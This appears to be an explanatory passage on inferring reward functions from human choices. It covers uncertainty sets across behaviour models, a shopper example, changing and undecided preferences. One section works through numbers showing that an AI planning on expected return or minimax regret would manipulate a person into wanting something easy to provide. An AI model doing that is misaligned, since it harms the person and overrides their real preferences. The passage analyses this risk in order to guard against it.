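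Suppose two models of human choice yield sets of reward functions whose Chebyshev centers are a Euclidean distance d apart and whose radii are R1 and R2. If neither enclosing ball contains the other, the union of the two sets fits into a ball of radius (R1 + R2 + d)/2. When each radius is 0.2 and the centers are 1 apart, this radius is 0.7, of which 0.5 comes from the disagreement between the models. If one model assumes an optimal person and the other allows a shortfall of up to t, the first set lies inside the second, so the union is the same as the second set.

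The observer can allow any chance that the shopper notices the plain pack. If that chance is 100%, the purchases imply a difference of −0.85. If it is 41%, they imply the true difference of 1, and lower chances imply larger differences. The union of these differences runs from −0.85 to 2.

| Estimate | Value | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Either estimate, if the shopper always sees both packs | −0.85 | 1.85 |
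| Chebyshev center of the union | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior on the difference and on the chance of noticing | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Both estimates improve greatly. The center is closer here because the true difference is fairly large; if the true difference were 0, the mean would be closer. The radius has risen from 0 to 1.42, and the observer no longer knows which pack the shopper prefers. This uncertainty accurately reflects the evidence, since more purchases of the same kind can't narrow the range, although pointing out the plain pack to the shopper would.

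Instead of taking a union, a Bayesian can put a prior on the behavior models and average over them. The data then reduce the weight of models that predict choices badly, whereas a union drops a model only if no reward function fits the choices under it. However, the model that predicts choices best doesn't necessarily lead to the right reward function. In the shopper's case, every chance of noticing from about 34% to 100% predicts the purchases equally well when paired with a suitable difference in reward, so the prior determines their weights.

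A stricter behavior model gives a smaller radius but is more likely to be wrong. Lazzati and Metelli consider this risk acceptable if no more feedback is available and the stricter model still seems realistic. If no realistic model has a small enough radius, the observer should conclude that the data are insufficient for the task.

The shopper example shows how tempting it is to be too strict. Lowering the allowed shortfall from 1.5 to 0.5 cuts the radius by 1, but the set, which used to contain the truth, now misses it by 0.5. The observer sees only the smaller radius. A sensible precaution is to choose the models before computing any radius, so that the wish for a small radius doesn't influence which models seem realistic.

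### Whether there is one true reward function

All of these guarantees depend on the person's reward function staying fixed, but preferences can change. Suppose that a person's weight for some feature rises from 0.2 to 0.8, that the early choices imply a weight of at most 0.3, and that the later ones imply at least 0.7. No weight fits all of them. If the options differ by one unit of the feature and each choice may fall short of the best option by up to 0.2, only a weight of 0.5 fits, and the set of fitting weights has a radius of zero. A noisy likelihood that ignores the change also leads to a compromise between the old and new weights. With either estimate, the observer has to discard old choices or model the change.

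Some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of questions changed people's answers, and others in which people revised their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. De Font-Reaulx asks what a system should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it is harmless. Their current choices reflect a reward function that favors smoking, but they would have one that doesn't if their beliefs were accurate. The system can't learn which of the two it should estimate from more data about the person's choices.

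Armstrong and Mindermann describe another problem, in which a system can manipulate a person into wanting something easy to provide. One reward function that fits all the behavior treats the new wants as genuine. Suppose the system gives this reward function a probability of only 1% and an ordinary one the other 99%. Without manipulation, the return is 10 under either reward function. With manipulation, it is 9.95 under the ordinary one and 100 under the other. The expected return from manipulation is therefore 10.85, so a system that plans on the posterior mean manipulates the person.

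Minimax regret also favors manipulating the person, as long as the second reward function has any probability above zero, because the maximum regret is 90 for refraining and only 0.05 for manipulating. Maximin return favors leaving the person alone, because the worst-case return is 10 for refraining and 9.95 for manipulating. A designer who uses either of the other two criteria has to exclude the second reward function or forbid the manipulation to avoid the problem.

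Finally, a person may have no preference between two options without considering them equally good. Someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music usually still can't decide after the law firm adds $500 to its offer. If the two had been equally good, the $500 would have made law the better option. We can represent such a person by a set of weight vectors and say that they prefer one option only if it scores higher under every weight vector in the set.

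Even with perfect information about this person, the feasible set would not shrink to a point, and its remaining radius would measure how undecided they are. A system that acted on the center or the mean would be making a choice that the person hasn't made. It can instead act on the preferences that all reward functions in the set share, and leave the choice between law and music to the person.
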